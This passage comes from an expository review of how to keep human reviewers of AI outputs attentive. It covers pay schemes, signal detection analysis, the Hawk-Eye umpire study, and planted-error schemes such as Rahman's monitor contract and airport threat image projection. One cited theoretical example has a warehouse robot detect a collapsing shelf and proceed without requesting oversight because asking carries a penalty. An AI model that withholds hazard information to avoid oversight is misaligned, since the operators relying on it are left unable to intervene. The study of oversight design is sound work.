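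Neglecting the other seven aspects could do harm, even though the system uses the AI's assessments of them anyway. A reviewer who looks at everything can report a problem that nobody asked about. Scientists could also learn to write papers that score well on the aspects only the AI assesses.

### Announced, random and hidden questions

A designer can make the questions less predictable, but this makes predictions less accurate. In tests by Tan and colleagues where the system asked about two or three aspects, choosing them at random increased the average prediction error by 0.08 to 0.17 points on the ten-point scale. A rule that chose aspects separately for each paper, based on the AI's assessments, increased the error by only 0.010 to 0.028 points.

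The timing of the questions matters more than whether they are random. If reviewers learn before reading a paper which three of the ten aspects they will be asked about, they can skip the other seven. Random selection then ensures only that, over many papers, reviewers examine every aspect. To make reviewers prepare for all ten, the system has to hide the selection until they have finished reading.

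Suppose a paper has ten aspects to review, effort e on an aspect costs the reviewer e²/2 dollars, and the company pays R × e for each of the three aspects it asks about. If the company announces the three in advance, the reviewer chooses e = R on those and nothing on the rest. If it picks them at random and keeps them secret, each aspect has a 30 per cent chance of counting, so the reviewer chooses e = 0.3R on all ten. With R at 50 cents, that means an effort of 0.5 on three aspects or 0.15 on ten. To get 0.5 on all ten, the company must raise R to $1.67, and its expected payment per paper is then $2.50, compared with 75 cents when it announces the three aspects.

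The company then pays for ten careful judgments but receives only three. That makes sense if reviewers can also report problems with the other seven aspects, or if missing a problem would have serious consequences. Otherwise, the company should announce its questions so reviewers can concentrate on them. It could also combine the two approaches by always asking about the three most useful aspects and adding a randomly chosen fourth after the reviewer has finished reading.

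Secrecy can also help when several people review related work. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) models an employer who assigns tasks at random and keeps the assignments and payments confidential. Workers then can't tell who can check whom, and this uncertainty lets the employer obtain effort at lower cost. The result would be hard to rely on if reviewers told each other their assignments and pay.

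Reviewers must also believe that random checks will happen. Checking is expensive, so a company that has promised it may be tempted to skip it once people are working hard. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) describes a solution from a 1991 paper by Jost, in which the employer either carries out the inspection or pays its cost to the worker, and so saves nothing by skipping it.

### How advice changes the search for information

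A deferral notice is one kind of advice that reaches people before they decide how much to investigate. Chen, Lin and Huang study such advice in general in *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026). In their model, a rational person receives advice from an AI, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. The cost of the information depends on how much uncertainty it removes.

If there are only two possible states of the world, such as "animal" and "no animal", AI advice provably never makes final decisions worse on average. People may investigate less, but what they learn from the AI makes up for it. With three or more states, advice can make decisions worse on average.

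In one example, a patient has a 10 per cent chance of a severe illness, a 30 per cent chance of a mild one and a 60 per cent chance of a condition that treatment makes worse. Treatment is worth 3, 1 and −3 respectively, and doing nothing is worth zero. Without AI, the doctor orders tests, and decisions are worth 0.364 on average. An AI then identifies every severe case perfectly, and the doctor treats those patients. For the others, the possible gain from treating a mild illness no longer justifies the tests, so the doctor neither tests nor treats. The average value of decisions falls by 17.6 per cent, to 0.1 × 3 = 0.30, even though the AI makes no mistakes. The doctor is still better off, because skipping the tests saves 0.244.

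Advice can also spread a reviewer's attention too thinly. In another example, a reviewer sorts cases into three serious categories and a routine one. When advice makes the routine category seem more likely, the reviewer shifts some attention to it and distinguishes less well among the serious ones. The loss in this example is only about 0.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations track whether advice reduces follow-up tests and checks, as well as whether final decisions are right.

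Under this theory, a rational saving of effort can't explain why showing the AI's prediction reduced accuracy in the Serengeti task, because the task had only two possible answers. Participants more likely gave the prediction too much weight, perhaps through the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe. The clinicians faced eight possible combinations of three conditions, so partial advice could in principle have led even a rational clinician to stop investigating too soon.

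Reviewers may also decide how closely to supervise an AI before they know whether it will ask for help. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the shelf is unsafe. Fetching the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so the expected value is 49 and the operator decides to trust the robot. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is about to collapse. But asking for oversight carries a penalty of 100, and the operator wouldn't treat the request as evidence of danger, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

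Without a signal, the operator would step in only if the chance of danger were above about 34 per cent. If the shared understanding is that the robot sends a request only when it has detected a hazard, a request is enough to make the operator stop it, however unlikely danger seemed beforehand. Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, or rare enough to be informative. The model is purely theoretical, but the photograph company's figures illustrate the same point. A reviewer who receives a query can infer a 30 per cent chance of an error when the system sends 50 photographs, but only a 2 per cent chance when it sends all 1,000.

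## Whether pay and accountability change how carefully people check

Suppose the photograph company offers its reviewer a bonus for every wrong label caught. On the economic view, each check is now worth more to the reviewer, who should look longer and see more. On the attention view, someone who has watched a screen for three hours can't see more just because the pay has gone up, but the bonus may make them more willing to call a doubtful label wrong. Both views can therefore predict that the reviewer will catch more wrong labels. To tell the two views apart, the company must also count the correct labels that the reviewer flags by mistake.

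### Seeing more or flagging more

In signal detection theory, each photograph gives the reviewer noisy evidence that its label is wrong. This evidence averages 0 for correct labels and d for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reviewer flags a label when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The distance d measures discrimination, the sensitivity that vigilance researchers argue about, and the threshold is what they call the criterion.

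If d and the threshold are both 1.5, the reviewer catches half of the wrong labels and flags 6.7 per cent of the correct ones. The table shows two ways a bonus could increase the share of wrong labels caught.

| | Wrong labels caught (of 20) | Correct labels flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 10 | 65 |
| Threshold falls to 1.0 | 14 | 155 |
| Discrimination rises to 2.0 | 14 | 65 |

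The company can work out which change occurred. If H is the share of wrong labels flagged and F the share of correct labels flagged, then

d = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the average, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.067) is −1.5. In the second row this gives 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5, so the reviewer sees no better than before. In the third it gives 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2.0.

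A bonus can increase effort, which researchers usually measure in seconds or clicks, without improving discrimination. If a reviewer could take several independent looks at a photograph and average them, discrimination would grow with the square root of the number of looks, so raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 would take about 1.8 times as many looks. But repeated looks at a blurred photograph are not independent, because each one shows the same blur.

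Designers sometimes want a lower threshold. In the second row, the company catches four more errors but also gets 90 more false flags. That trade is worthwhile if the errors are dangerous and a flag takes only a few seconds to clear.

### Rewards for finding rare targets

Rewards can sharply reduce misses even if people get no better at telling targets from non-targets. Suppose that 1 per cent of images contain a target, d is 2 and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. At the threshold of 99 to 1 calculated earlier, a searcher finds about 10 per cent of targets. If a bonus makes a miss ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 9.9 to 1 and the same searcher finds 44 per cent. False alarms rise from about 0.5 to 16 in every 1,000 images.

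When motivation or higher rewards lead people to miss fewer rare targets, that alone doesn't show that they have become better at telling targets from other items. Rarity mainly makes people need more evidence before they report a target, so higher rewards probably work mainly by making them need less.

Pay may do less to improve performance on long watches, because people can become less able to tell signals from non-signals, and changing how readily they report a signal can't restore that ability. Urging people to be attentive didn't help in Norman Mackworth's clock test, but this is weak evidence about pay, since the watchers gained nothing by complying. A fair test of the economic view would offer a real reward late in a long watch and report false alarms as well as misses.

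### Paying people to work without the AI

In some systems, the person sees the AI's answer and chooses whether to accept it or work out their own. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a fully informed and rational person may accept the AI's answer even when their own would be more likely to be right. Let m be the chance that the AI is right and h the chance that the person would be. A correct answer earns R, a wrong one costs D, and working it out takes effort worth c. Accepting is worth mR − (1 − m)D, and working alone is worth hR − (1 − h)D − c. The person therefore accepts if

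m ≥ h − c/(R + D).

Suppose an employee who does the work would be right 80 per cent of the time, values the effort at 5 cents, earns 50 cents for a correct answer and faces no fine. The employee will accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 70 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 72 per cent of the time, the employer loses eight percentage points of accuracy, even though the employee has judged the AI correctly and is still attentive. If a correct answer earns $1, the cut-off rises to 75 per cent and the employee does the work.

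Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, b, for correct answers that people reach by themselves. The condition becomes

m ≥ h + (bh − c)/(R + D).

The bias disappears when the bonus b equals c/h, which is 6.25 cents in the example with the 50-cent reward. A larger bonus creates the opposite bias. With a 50-cent bonus, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the person would reject even a perfect AI.

An experiment recruited 180 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. People usually do better than the AI on ten of the images, worse on another ten, and about equally well on the rest. Participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, then clicked either to accept the label or to solve the image themselves. Under every scheme, they could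 earn at most £1.80 for accuracy.

| Pay per correct answer | AI's label accepted | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p if solved alone when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses made people accept the AI's label much less often. Accuracy hardly changed overall, but the targeted bonus raised it from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent on the images where people usually do better. Holstein and colleagues conclude that a bonus works if it directs effort to the cases where human judgment adds most.

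The evidence for better accuracy is much weaker than the reported statistics suggest. The targeted bonus improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations overall. With 60 people in each group, a gain of that size would normally give a t-value (the difference divided by its margin of uncertainty) of about 0.5, and significance requires roughly 2. The reported value is 5.0, which would require about 6,700 people per group. The analysis gives more weight to participants whose accuracy could be measured more precisely, and these weights add up to roughly that number, so the test probably used the total weight as the number of people. Calculated with the actual number of people, the gain on the images where people do better would have a t-value of about 1.4. The drop in acceptance is large enough to be significant on any reasonable calculation.

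The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased the mental effort they reported. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay, so a company that needs to get through many cases quickly might prefer ordinary pay.

Much of the bonuses' effect was to make people more willing to override the AI in general. Under the targeted bonus, people accepted the AI's label less often both on images where people do better than the AI (13 per cent, down from 22) and on images where the AI does better (52 per cent, down from 73). Accuracy on the second group still rose, perhaps because many people who clicked "solve" then entered the AI's label.

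Participants could earn the bonus by clicking "solve" and copying the AI's label from memory, as long as the AI was right. The rate of self-solved answers that matched the AI's was 17 per cent under ordinary pay, 32 per cent with the targeted bonus and 45 per cent with the flat one. Some of these matches were honest, since people who work alone often reach the same right answer as the AI. But participants also wrote that they had chosen to solve images when they already agreed with the AI, to collect the bonus.

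The experiment shifted a fixed sum between two kinds of reward, so it can't show whether higher total pay would make people work more carefully. Five minutes is also too short to test for the kind of decline the attention view describes. Over months, reviewers would have more time to discover that they can profit by copying the AI's answers, and a company that couldn't detect the copying would be paying extra for those same answers.

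### When the AI makes more mistakes

The economic view also predicts that, for the same pay scheme, people will put in less effort when the AI they work with is better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each decided which of 44 job applicants to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skill. The recruiters had to judge applicants only on that skill, so every decision had a right answer. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

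Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with a system how often it was right. The recruiters judged twelve practice applications with feedback, then 32 more without feedback. The website recorded how long they spent on each application and how many times they clicked to open parts of it. The figures below adjust for differences between recruiters and exclude 19 who failed an attention check.

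| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent 38 per cent less time on each application than those with the 75 per cent AI. The small model predicts a drop of 40 per cent, because it makes effort proportional to the AI's error rate, which falls from 25 to 15 per cent. However, it also predicts that recruiters with a nearly perfect AI will make almost no effort, and they still spent 19 seconds on each application and opened as much of it as the other recruiters did. They may have felt that being paid by the hour obliged them to read the applications.

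Recruiters with the better AI were no quicker than those working without AI, but recruiters with the worse AI took ten seconds longer than those working alone. The number of clicks didn't differ reliably between the groups, so the recruiters with the worse AI probably spent the extra time weighing its advice against the application rather than opening more of the application.

The evidence that the extra time improved decisions is weak. The one-percentage-point difference between the two imperfect systems could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that gives more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones. On that scale, the group with the worse AI did about 0.2 points better, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The paper's main claim, that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, is based on this second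 measure.

In a critical blog post, *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that the AI with 85 per cent accuracy would have done far better alone. Recruiters overrode it often enough to bring accuracy down to 74 per cent, so on this task they needed to intervene less. Collins also notes that the instructions said the better system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded to this wording instead of the error rate. Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a replication but thinks the difference in time is more likely to hold. The study was still an unpublished working paper when Collins wrote in December 2024.

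The recruiters' attention showed no sign of running out. Those without AI were right 70.9 per cent of the time in the first half of the main task and 73.8 per cent in the second. But the job took about an hour, and a recruiter who screens applications every day for months might behave differently. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people engaged with a good AI. The experiment couldn't test this because everyone had the same bonus.

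### When a machine can overrule the person

People may also take more care to avoid being shown to be wrong, even if the mistake costs them no money. Some evidence comes from several years of umpiring in professional tennis. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge an umpire's call on whether a ball had landed in or out. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball to within about 3.6 millimetres, then showed the result on a large stadium screen and could overturn the call.

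In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared umpires' mistakes in 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with Hawk-Eye and 589 played afterwards. They could identify mistakes in the earlier matches because Hawk-Eye was already recording them for television. The tour didn't use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires at the time, so it is unlikely that umpires were protecting their careers.

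Before the change, umpires got 13.9 per cent of calls wrong when the ball landed within 100 millimetres of the line. The error rate then fell by about 1.1 percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The mix of mistakes changed more. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 points from about 25 per cent. Wrong "out" calls on balls just inside the line became less common.

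Umpires probably call doubtful balls "in" to avoid having to sort out a wrong "out" call. When a player successfully challenges a wrong "in" call, the challenger gets the point. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, often in front of an angry player.

After the change, umpires raised their threshold for calling the closest balls out, but their discrimination between balls that were in and out did not improve. For balls within 20 millimetres of the line, the published rates imply that umpires wrongly called "in" about 25 per cent of the outside balls before the change and 34 per cent after it. They wrongly called "out" about 40 per cent of the inside balls before and 36 per cent after. If the task is to detect balls that are out, d, the measure of discrimination, was about 0.9 before and 0.8 after.

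For balls that landed between 20 and 100 millimetres from the line, which are easier to judge, the error rate fell by about two percentage points, from between 8 and 9 per cent. A reasonable interpretation is that umpires concentrated harder, which helped when they could see where the ball landed, and protected themselves when they couldn't.

In a February 2025 version of their paper, Almog and colleagues also estimated how much being overruled bothers umpires. Their model assumes that umpires find attention tiring and weigh that against the discomfort of making mistakes. They used calls from before Hawk-Eye review to estimate how tiring attention was, then calculated how much extra discomfort would explain the calls made afterwards. They concluded that umpires cared 37 per cent more about wrong "out" calls once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. The figure depends on the model, because nobody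 asked the umpires how they felt, and it would include the effect of any other reason for avoiding such calls. Almog and colleagues removed the estimate from the main text in a November 2026 revision.

In the revision, Almog and colleagues add that after Hawk-Eye overturned a call, umpires shifted their later close calls in the same match away from the kind of mistake it had exposed. The main result is also less secure than it first appeared. Only seven tournaments in the data took place without challenges, and when the comparison is limited to events observed both with and without them, the main effect is about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant.

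A change in the mix of errors can matter more than a change in their number. For every 100 close calls, umpires' initial wrong "in" calls rose from 5.6 to 6.2 and their initial wrong "out" calls fell from 8.3 to 6.3. About nine errors remained after successful challenges, compared with about ten if umpires had kept making the same mistakes as before, so their response made the system look better. But if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the same response would have made the system less valuable than a simple forecast based on their earlier mistakes suggested. Differences of that size are common in medicine, where a missed disease may be far worse than an unnecessary test.

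Of these cases, only tennis shows how people adapt over a long period. The shift towards "in" calls was larger after the middle of 2007 than in the first year and a half, although other things may have changed in that time. A trial lasting a few weeks might have missed most of the shift.

Unlike most reviewers, umpires decide first and the machine corrects them. They also work in public, and almost everyone accepts that Hawk-Eye is right. But a company that rechecks its reviewers' decisions can create the same lopsided pressure. Suppose a hospital investigates every case in which a doctor overrules the AI, and hardly any in which the doctor agrees with it. Doctors will then be told when they wrongly overrule the AI, but usually not when they wrongly agree with it. If they respond as umpires seem to have done, they will want stronger evidence before overruling the AI, and will let more of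 its errors through. To avoid this, the hospital would have to investigate a share of the agreements too.

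## Whether planted errors can keep reviewers checking

Paying reviewers for correct answers becomes very expensive as the AI improves. To address this, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them.

### How planted errors change the incentive

For each case, the system plants an error with probability ρ by displaying a wrong AI output on a case whose right answer the designer already knows. Otherwise it displays the AI's usual output. The reviewer knows ρ but not which cases contain planted errors, so must choose how hard to look before finding out. The reviewer earns a bonus of b dollars for each planted error they correct.

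In the small model, a reviewer who puts in effort e catches a planted error with probability e. After subtracting the cost of effort, the reviewer expects to earn

ρbe − e²/2

per case in bonuses. This is highest when

e = ρb,

up to the maximum of 1, whatever the AI's own error rate. If ρ is 5 per cent and the bonus is $10, the reviewer chooses an effort of 0.5. The company then pays an average of 0.05 × $10 × 0.5, or 25 cents, per case.

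Known-answer cases don't have this effect, because a reviewer who copies an accurate AI gets nearly all of them right. The same reviewer would get every planted error wrong and earn no bonus. The table shows what the company must pay to sustain an effort of 0.5 when 5 per cent of cases carry a reward.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct known answer | Pay per case | Bonus per planted error caught | Pay per case |
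|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $4.75 | $10 | $0.25 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $49.75 | $10 | $0.25 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $499.75 | $10 | $0.25 |

The photograph company would add about 53 planted errors to the day's 1,000 photographs. Its reviewer would catch about 26 of them, earning roughly $265, and would also catch ten of the 20 real errors. Paying for each correct answer instead would cost $24,750 a day to catch the same number of real errors. If the company used planted errors, it would also have to prepare them and pay for the time the reviewer spends on them.

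If reviewers dislike uncertain pay, the bonus has to be larger, and frequent small bonuses cost the company less than rare large ones. Suppose a reviewer values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth only ten times as much as $1. With errors planted in 5 per cent of cases, an effort of 0.5 requires a bonus of $100, which costs $2.50 a case on average. With errors planted in 20 per cent of cases, it requires a bonus of only $6.25, which costs about 63 cents a case.

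### Choosing which cases to label

Companies often buy labels to estimate something, such as the share of voters who approve of a speech. An AI can predict every voter's answer cheaply, and people can check some of the predictions. Standard methods for choosing which predictions to check assume the human label is right. Yin and colleagues drop that assumption and jointly choose which cases to check, how often to plant errors and how large the bonus should be, within one budget.

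Let f(Xᵢ) be the AI's prediction for case i and Yᵢ the label the reviewer submits. The company sends the case to a reviewer with probability π(Xᵢ), and the reviewer corrects an AI error with probability q(eᵢ). Let ξᵢ be 1 if the company sends the case and 0 if it doesn't, and let ζᵢ be 1 if the case has no planted error and 0 if it has one. The estimate of the average is

θ̂ = (1/n) × Σ [f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) × ξᵢζᵢ/((1 − ρ) × π(Xᵢ) × q(eᵢ))].

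The formula starts from the AI's predictions and adds the reviewers' corrections, scaled up to account for the errors nobody corrected. Suppose the company sends reviewers one case in ten, plants errors in 5 per cent of those, and the reviewers catch half of the errors. The chance that a given AI error leads to a usable correction is 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 4.75 per cent, so the formula counts each correction about 21 times. Some errors get too much weight and most get none, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

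The correction is unbiased only if the company knows q. If the company thinks reviewers catch half of the errors but they catch only a quarter, the total correction will be half as large as it should be. The company can also estimate q from the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, provided that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. With 53 planted errors a day, a month of data would give that share to within about three percentage points.

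The best sampling rule makes π(Xᵢ), the probability of checking a case, proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error on that case. If the expected squared error is four times as large for young voters as for old ones, the company should check young voters' predictions twice as often. The best bonus depends on w, the fixed fee for each case. In the small model, each checked case costs w + e² and its value to the estimate is proportional to e, so the company should maximise e/(w + e²). This ratio is largest when e² = w, so the company should spend as much on bonuses as on fixed fees. A fee of 25 cents gives an effort of 0.5, as in the example above.

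Yin and colleagues ran simulations on two existing datasets to see how much this could save. One was a survey of Americans' approval of messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 election. The other concerned the link between a chemical change in proteins and protein regions with no fixed shape. For equally precise estimates, their method cost about 80 per cent less on the survey data and about 70 per cent less on the protein data than methods that ignore incentives.

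All the reviewers were simulated. They followed the small model's formulas for effort and its cost, and the comparison methods had to pay enough for an effort of 0.8. The results therefore show what planted errors would save if people behaved as the model assumes. In another test on the survey data, the simulated reviewers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the expected effort, and the method still gave more precise estimates than the others for the same budget.

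### Rahman's answer to who monitors the monitor

The economist David Rahman had already used planted errors to solve a more general problem. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) asks how to motivate someone whose job is to observe, when observing takes effort and nobody else sees the result. A draft Rahman circulated in 2010 begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant, and Bob, who is supposed to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills.

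If Ann pays Bob for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. The same is true if she pays him for reporting none, and a flat wage gives him no reason to count. In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob for reporting a mismatch if she took money and for reporting none if she didn't. Bob has to count the till to know which report will earn his wage.

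This can still be expensive if Ann seldom takes money. Suppose she takes money one night in 20, and counting takes effort that Bob values at $1. Bob could skip the count, always report no mismatch and still be paid on 95 per cent of nights, so the wage has to be at least $20 to make counting worthwhile. Rahman's main example avoids this by paying more for the rarer answer. A monitor called Robinson checks whether a worker called Friday is working, and the owner sometimes secretly tells Friday to shirk. If μ is the probability that the owner tells Friday to work, Robinson earns 1/μ dollars for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) dollars for correctly reporting shirking.

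With μ at 95 per cent, those payments are about $1.05 and $20. If Robinson checks, he expects to earn $2 for effort he values at $1. If he always reports that Friday worked, without checking, he expects to earn $1. Both options leave him $1 better off, so he is just willing to check, and any small increase in the payments would make checking strictly better. As the owner tells Friday to shirk less often, the expected payment for checking stays at $2, but the reward for catching him becomes very large. Rahman notes that limits on what an employer can pay would rule out the most extreme versions.

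Real errors weaken Bob's incentive to report under Ann's arrangement. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob will lose his wage by reporting the mismatch. He still does better to report as long as Ann is more likely than the waiter to have caused it, but if thefts were more common than her tests, he would do better to keep quiet. For example, if Ann takes money on 5 per cent of nights and a waiter steals on 2 per cent of the others, she causes about 72 per cent of mismatches, so Bob does better to report them.

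Rahman also points out that the contract fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do. At the photograph company, reviewers who received the same planted errors could warn one another. Adding another layer of supervision may not help. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain of guardians who care only about material rewards and can negotiate with their neighbours to avoid punishments. Monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited.

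### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted threats for years, mainly because people miss more weapons when weapons are rare. A system called threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns immediately whether they caught it. Schwaninger and Wales write in *One year later* that the principle predates airport screening, citing Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of how to improve the work of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

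Many countries require airports to use threat image projection. Airports also use it to measure screeners' performance, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The incentive to look is therefore mostly to avoid failing, whereas Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for success.

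Screeners in ordinary baggage screening have no AI judgment to copy. A system that the US Federal Aviation Administration prepared to test in the 1990s is a closer parallel to AI-assisted review. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, describe a scanner that raises an alarm when it detects a possible explosive and leaves a person to decide whether the threat is real. A screener who sees many false alarms may start to clear them without looking properly, and planted threats make that risky. Cormier and Fobes planned trials at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila to find out whether planting threats improved detection, but their document contains no results.

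At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88 per cent of planted threats. This doesn't show that planting made them more careful, because the study didn't compare them with screeners who received no planted threats. Planting also doesn't stop attention from declining. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes, and their detection rate fell faster as the shift went on.

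### Whether reviewers can recognise planted errors

The bonus for planted errors motivates reviewers to check ordinary cases only if they think those cases might contain one. In the small model, a reviewer's effort on a case equals b times the probability they assign to the case being planted. If that probability falls from 5 to 4 per cent, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If reviewers can recognise every planted error before they start checking, they will make no effort on the other cases.

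Partial recognition can also mislead the company. Suppose half of the planted errors are obvious at a glance, so the reviewer collects the bonus on those without effort. Only about 2.6 per cent of the remaining cases contain a planted error, so effort on them falls to 0.26. The reviewer then catches 63 per cent of planted errors but only 26 per cent of real ones. A company that looked only at the catch rate for planted errors would think its reviewers were working harder than before.

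Evidence from airports suggests that planted threats often look artificial, but that this usually matters less than one might expect. In the 2022 study, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. They judged 34 per cent unrealistic, either because of a visible flaw, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or because they thought no terrorist would put a weapon in that place. Threats on loose items in a tray were judged unrealistic 65 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for threats in bags.

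The same team then had 83 other screeners search those images mixed with harmless ones (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find. The team estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to about 12.8 per cent. About one planted image in six had the flaw, so screeners who caught 88 per cent of threats can't have been relying on it alone.

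A more serious problem was that many planted threats were in bags that were easy to search. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left those bags out, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the rate for planted threats overstates how many real ones screeners would find. The studies also don't rule out that screeners get used to the weapons in the system's image library and become worse at noticing anything else.

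Yin and colleagues recommend planting genuine past errors, which have the same style as the AI's current mistakes. Reviewers then have to check the output itself to tell whether it is wrong. But the company can reuse only errors that somebody found, which leaves out the kinds that reviewers always miss. There may also be too few past errors. The photograph company's reviewer catches ten real errors a day, and the scheme uses about 53, so each would have to appear about five times. A reviewer might well remember a photograph they had already corrected.

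The company can make more planted errors by altering correct AI outputs, for instance by changing a date in a summary. Yin and colleagues argue that planted errors needn't imitate real ones perfectly if finding them takes the same work. Someone who has to compare a whole summary with its source will notice other mistakes while doing so. For numerical answers, the designer has to choose the size of the change carefully. If the AI measures a tumour at 21 millimetres, a careful doctor may accept an altered figure of 22, but would reject 80 without measuring the tumour.

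They suggest mixing altered outputs with past errors to make planted errors harder to recognise. The planted errors also need to vary in kind, because reviewers may look only for the kinds that earn a bonus. If the photograph company plants wrong species names but never wrong counts of animals, a reviewer will soon learn to check the name and skip the counting. Frequent practice at finding one kind of error may do little to help reviewers find another, as the letter-search experiment by Godwin and colleagues suggests.

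### False alarms

Planting errors raises the share of errors in the queue, which should lead reviewers to flag more cases even without a bonus. At the photograph company, the share of wrong labels rises from 2 to 6.9 per cent. Suppose that discrimination, d, is 2, and the reviewer considers a miss as bad as a false alarm and adjusts to the new rate. The reviewer then catches about eight real errors a day, up from about three, but also wrongly flags about ten correct labels, up from about two. The company gains if missing an error costs it more than about twice as much as a false alarm.

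*The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a study of simulated baggage searches in which 98 per cent of bags contained a target. Searchers became too willing to report targets, and false alarms increased. No company would plant that many errors, but the result suggests that designers should measure false alarms as they raise the planting rate.

The bonus can add to the problem. Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one, but if there are only two possible labels, a reviewer could reverse every label without looking and collect the bonus on every planted error. That would earn 50 cents a case with no effort, compared with 25 cents for honest work. A company would notice this, but it might not notice a reviewer who reversed a few extra labels when unsure.

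One remedy is to follow Rahman's contract, which pays for correctly reporting that nothing is wrong as well as for finding a problem. The photograph company could add an equal number of known-answer cases on which the AI is right, and pay $10 for leaving each of those unchanged. A reviewer who copied every AI answer, or reversed every one, would then earn 50 cents a case. A reviewer who chose an effort of 0.5 would earn 75 cents for 12.5 cents' worth of effort, a net gain of 62.5 cents. The company's cost would triple, but it still wouldn't depend on the AI's error rate.

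### Planted errors that reviewers miss

At an effort of 0.5, the photograph company's reviewer misses about 26 planted errors a day and ten real ones. If the company failed to remove the missed planted errors afterwards, the scheme would do more harm than good. Removing them is easy with labels, because the system has the right answer on file. Yin and colleagues' estimate excludes cases with planted errors.

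Other settings need more protection. If a coding agent shows a planted dangerous command, the system must block the command even if the user approves it. In a hospital, a false AI reading planted on a current patient's scan could influence a doctor before anyone corrected it. Using an old scan would be safer, but the doctor might notice that it belonged to someone else. Airports face the same difficulty with pre-recorded images of whole bags, which Riz à Porta and colleagues say can be used only where screeners can't see the real bag.

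### What reviewers should know about the tests

The scheme works only if reviewers know that the company plants errors, since their effort depends on how likely they think a planted error is. The company hides only which cases contain one. Reviewers can also check roughly whether it is keeping its promise. Someone who expects about 26 bonuses a day and gets five will soon suspect that the company is planting fewer errors than it said.

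In Anthropic's test of coding prompts, however, the testers didn't know that a dangerous command was coming and received no bonus for refusing it. Such a test can measure how often people check, but it gives them no advance reason to check.

Yin and colleagues call for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for reviewers' autonomy. How reviewers feel about the tests probably depends on what happens when they fail. Rahman's examples of similar schemes include shops hiring mystery shoppers and police departments dropping wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. The airport studies asked screeners whether planted threats looked real, but not whether they minded being tested. Riz à Porta and colleagues do expect screeners to take their scores more seriously and find them more motivating if fewer of the images look fake.

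### Buying a second opinion instead

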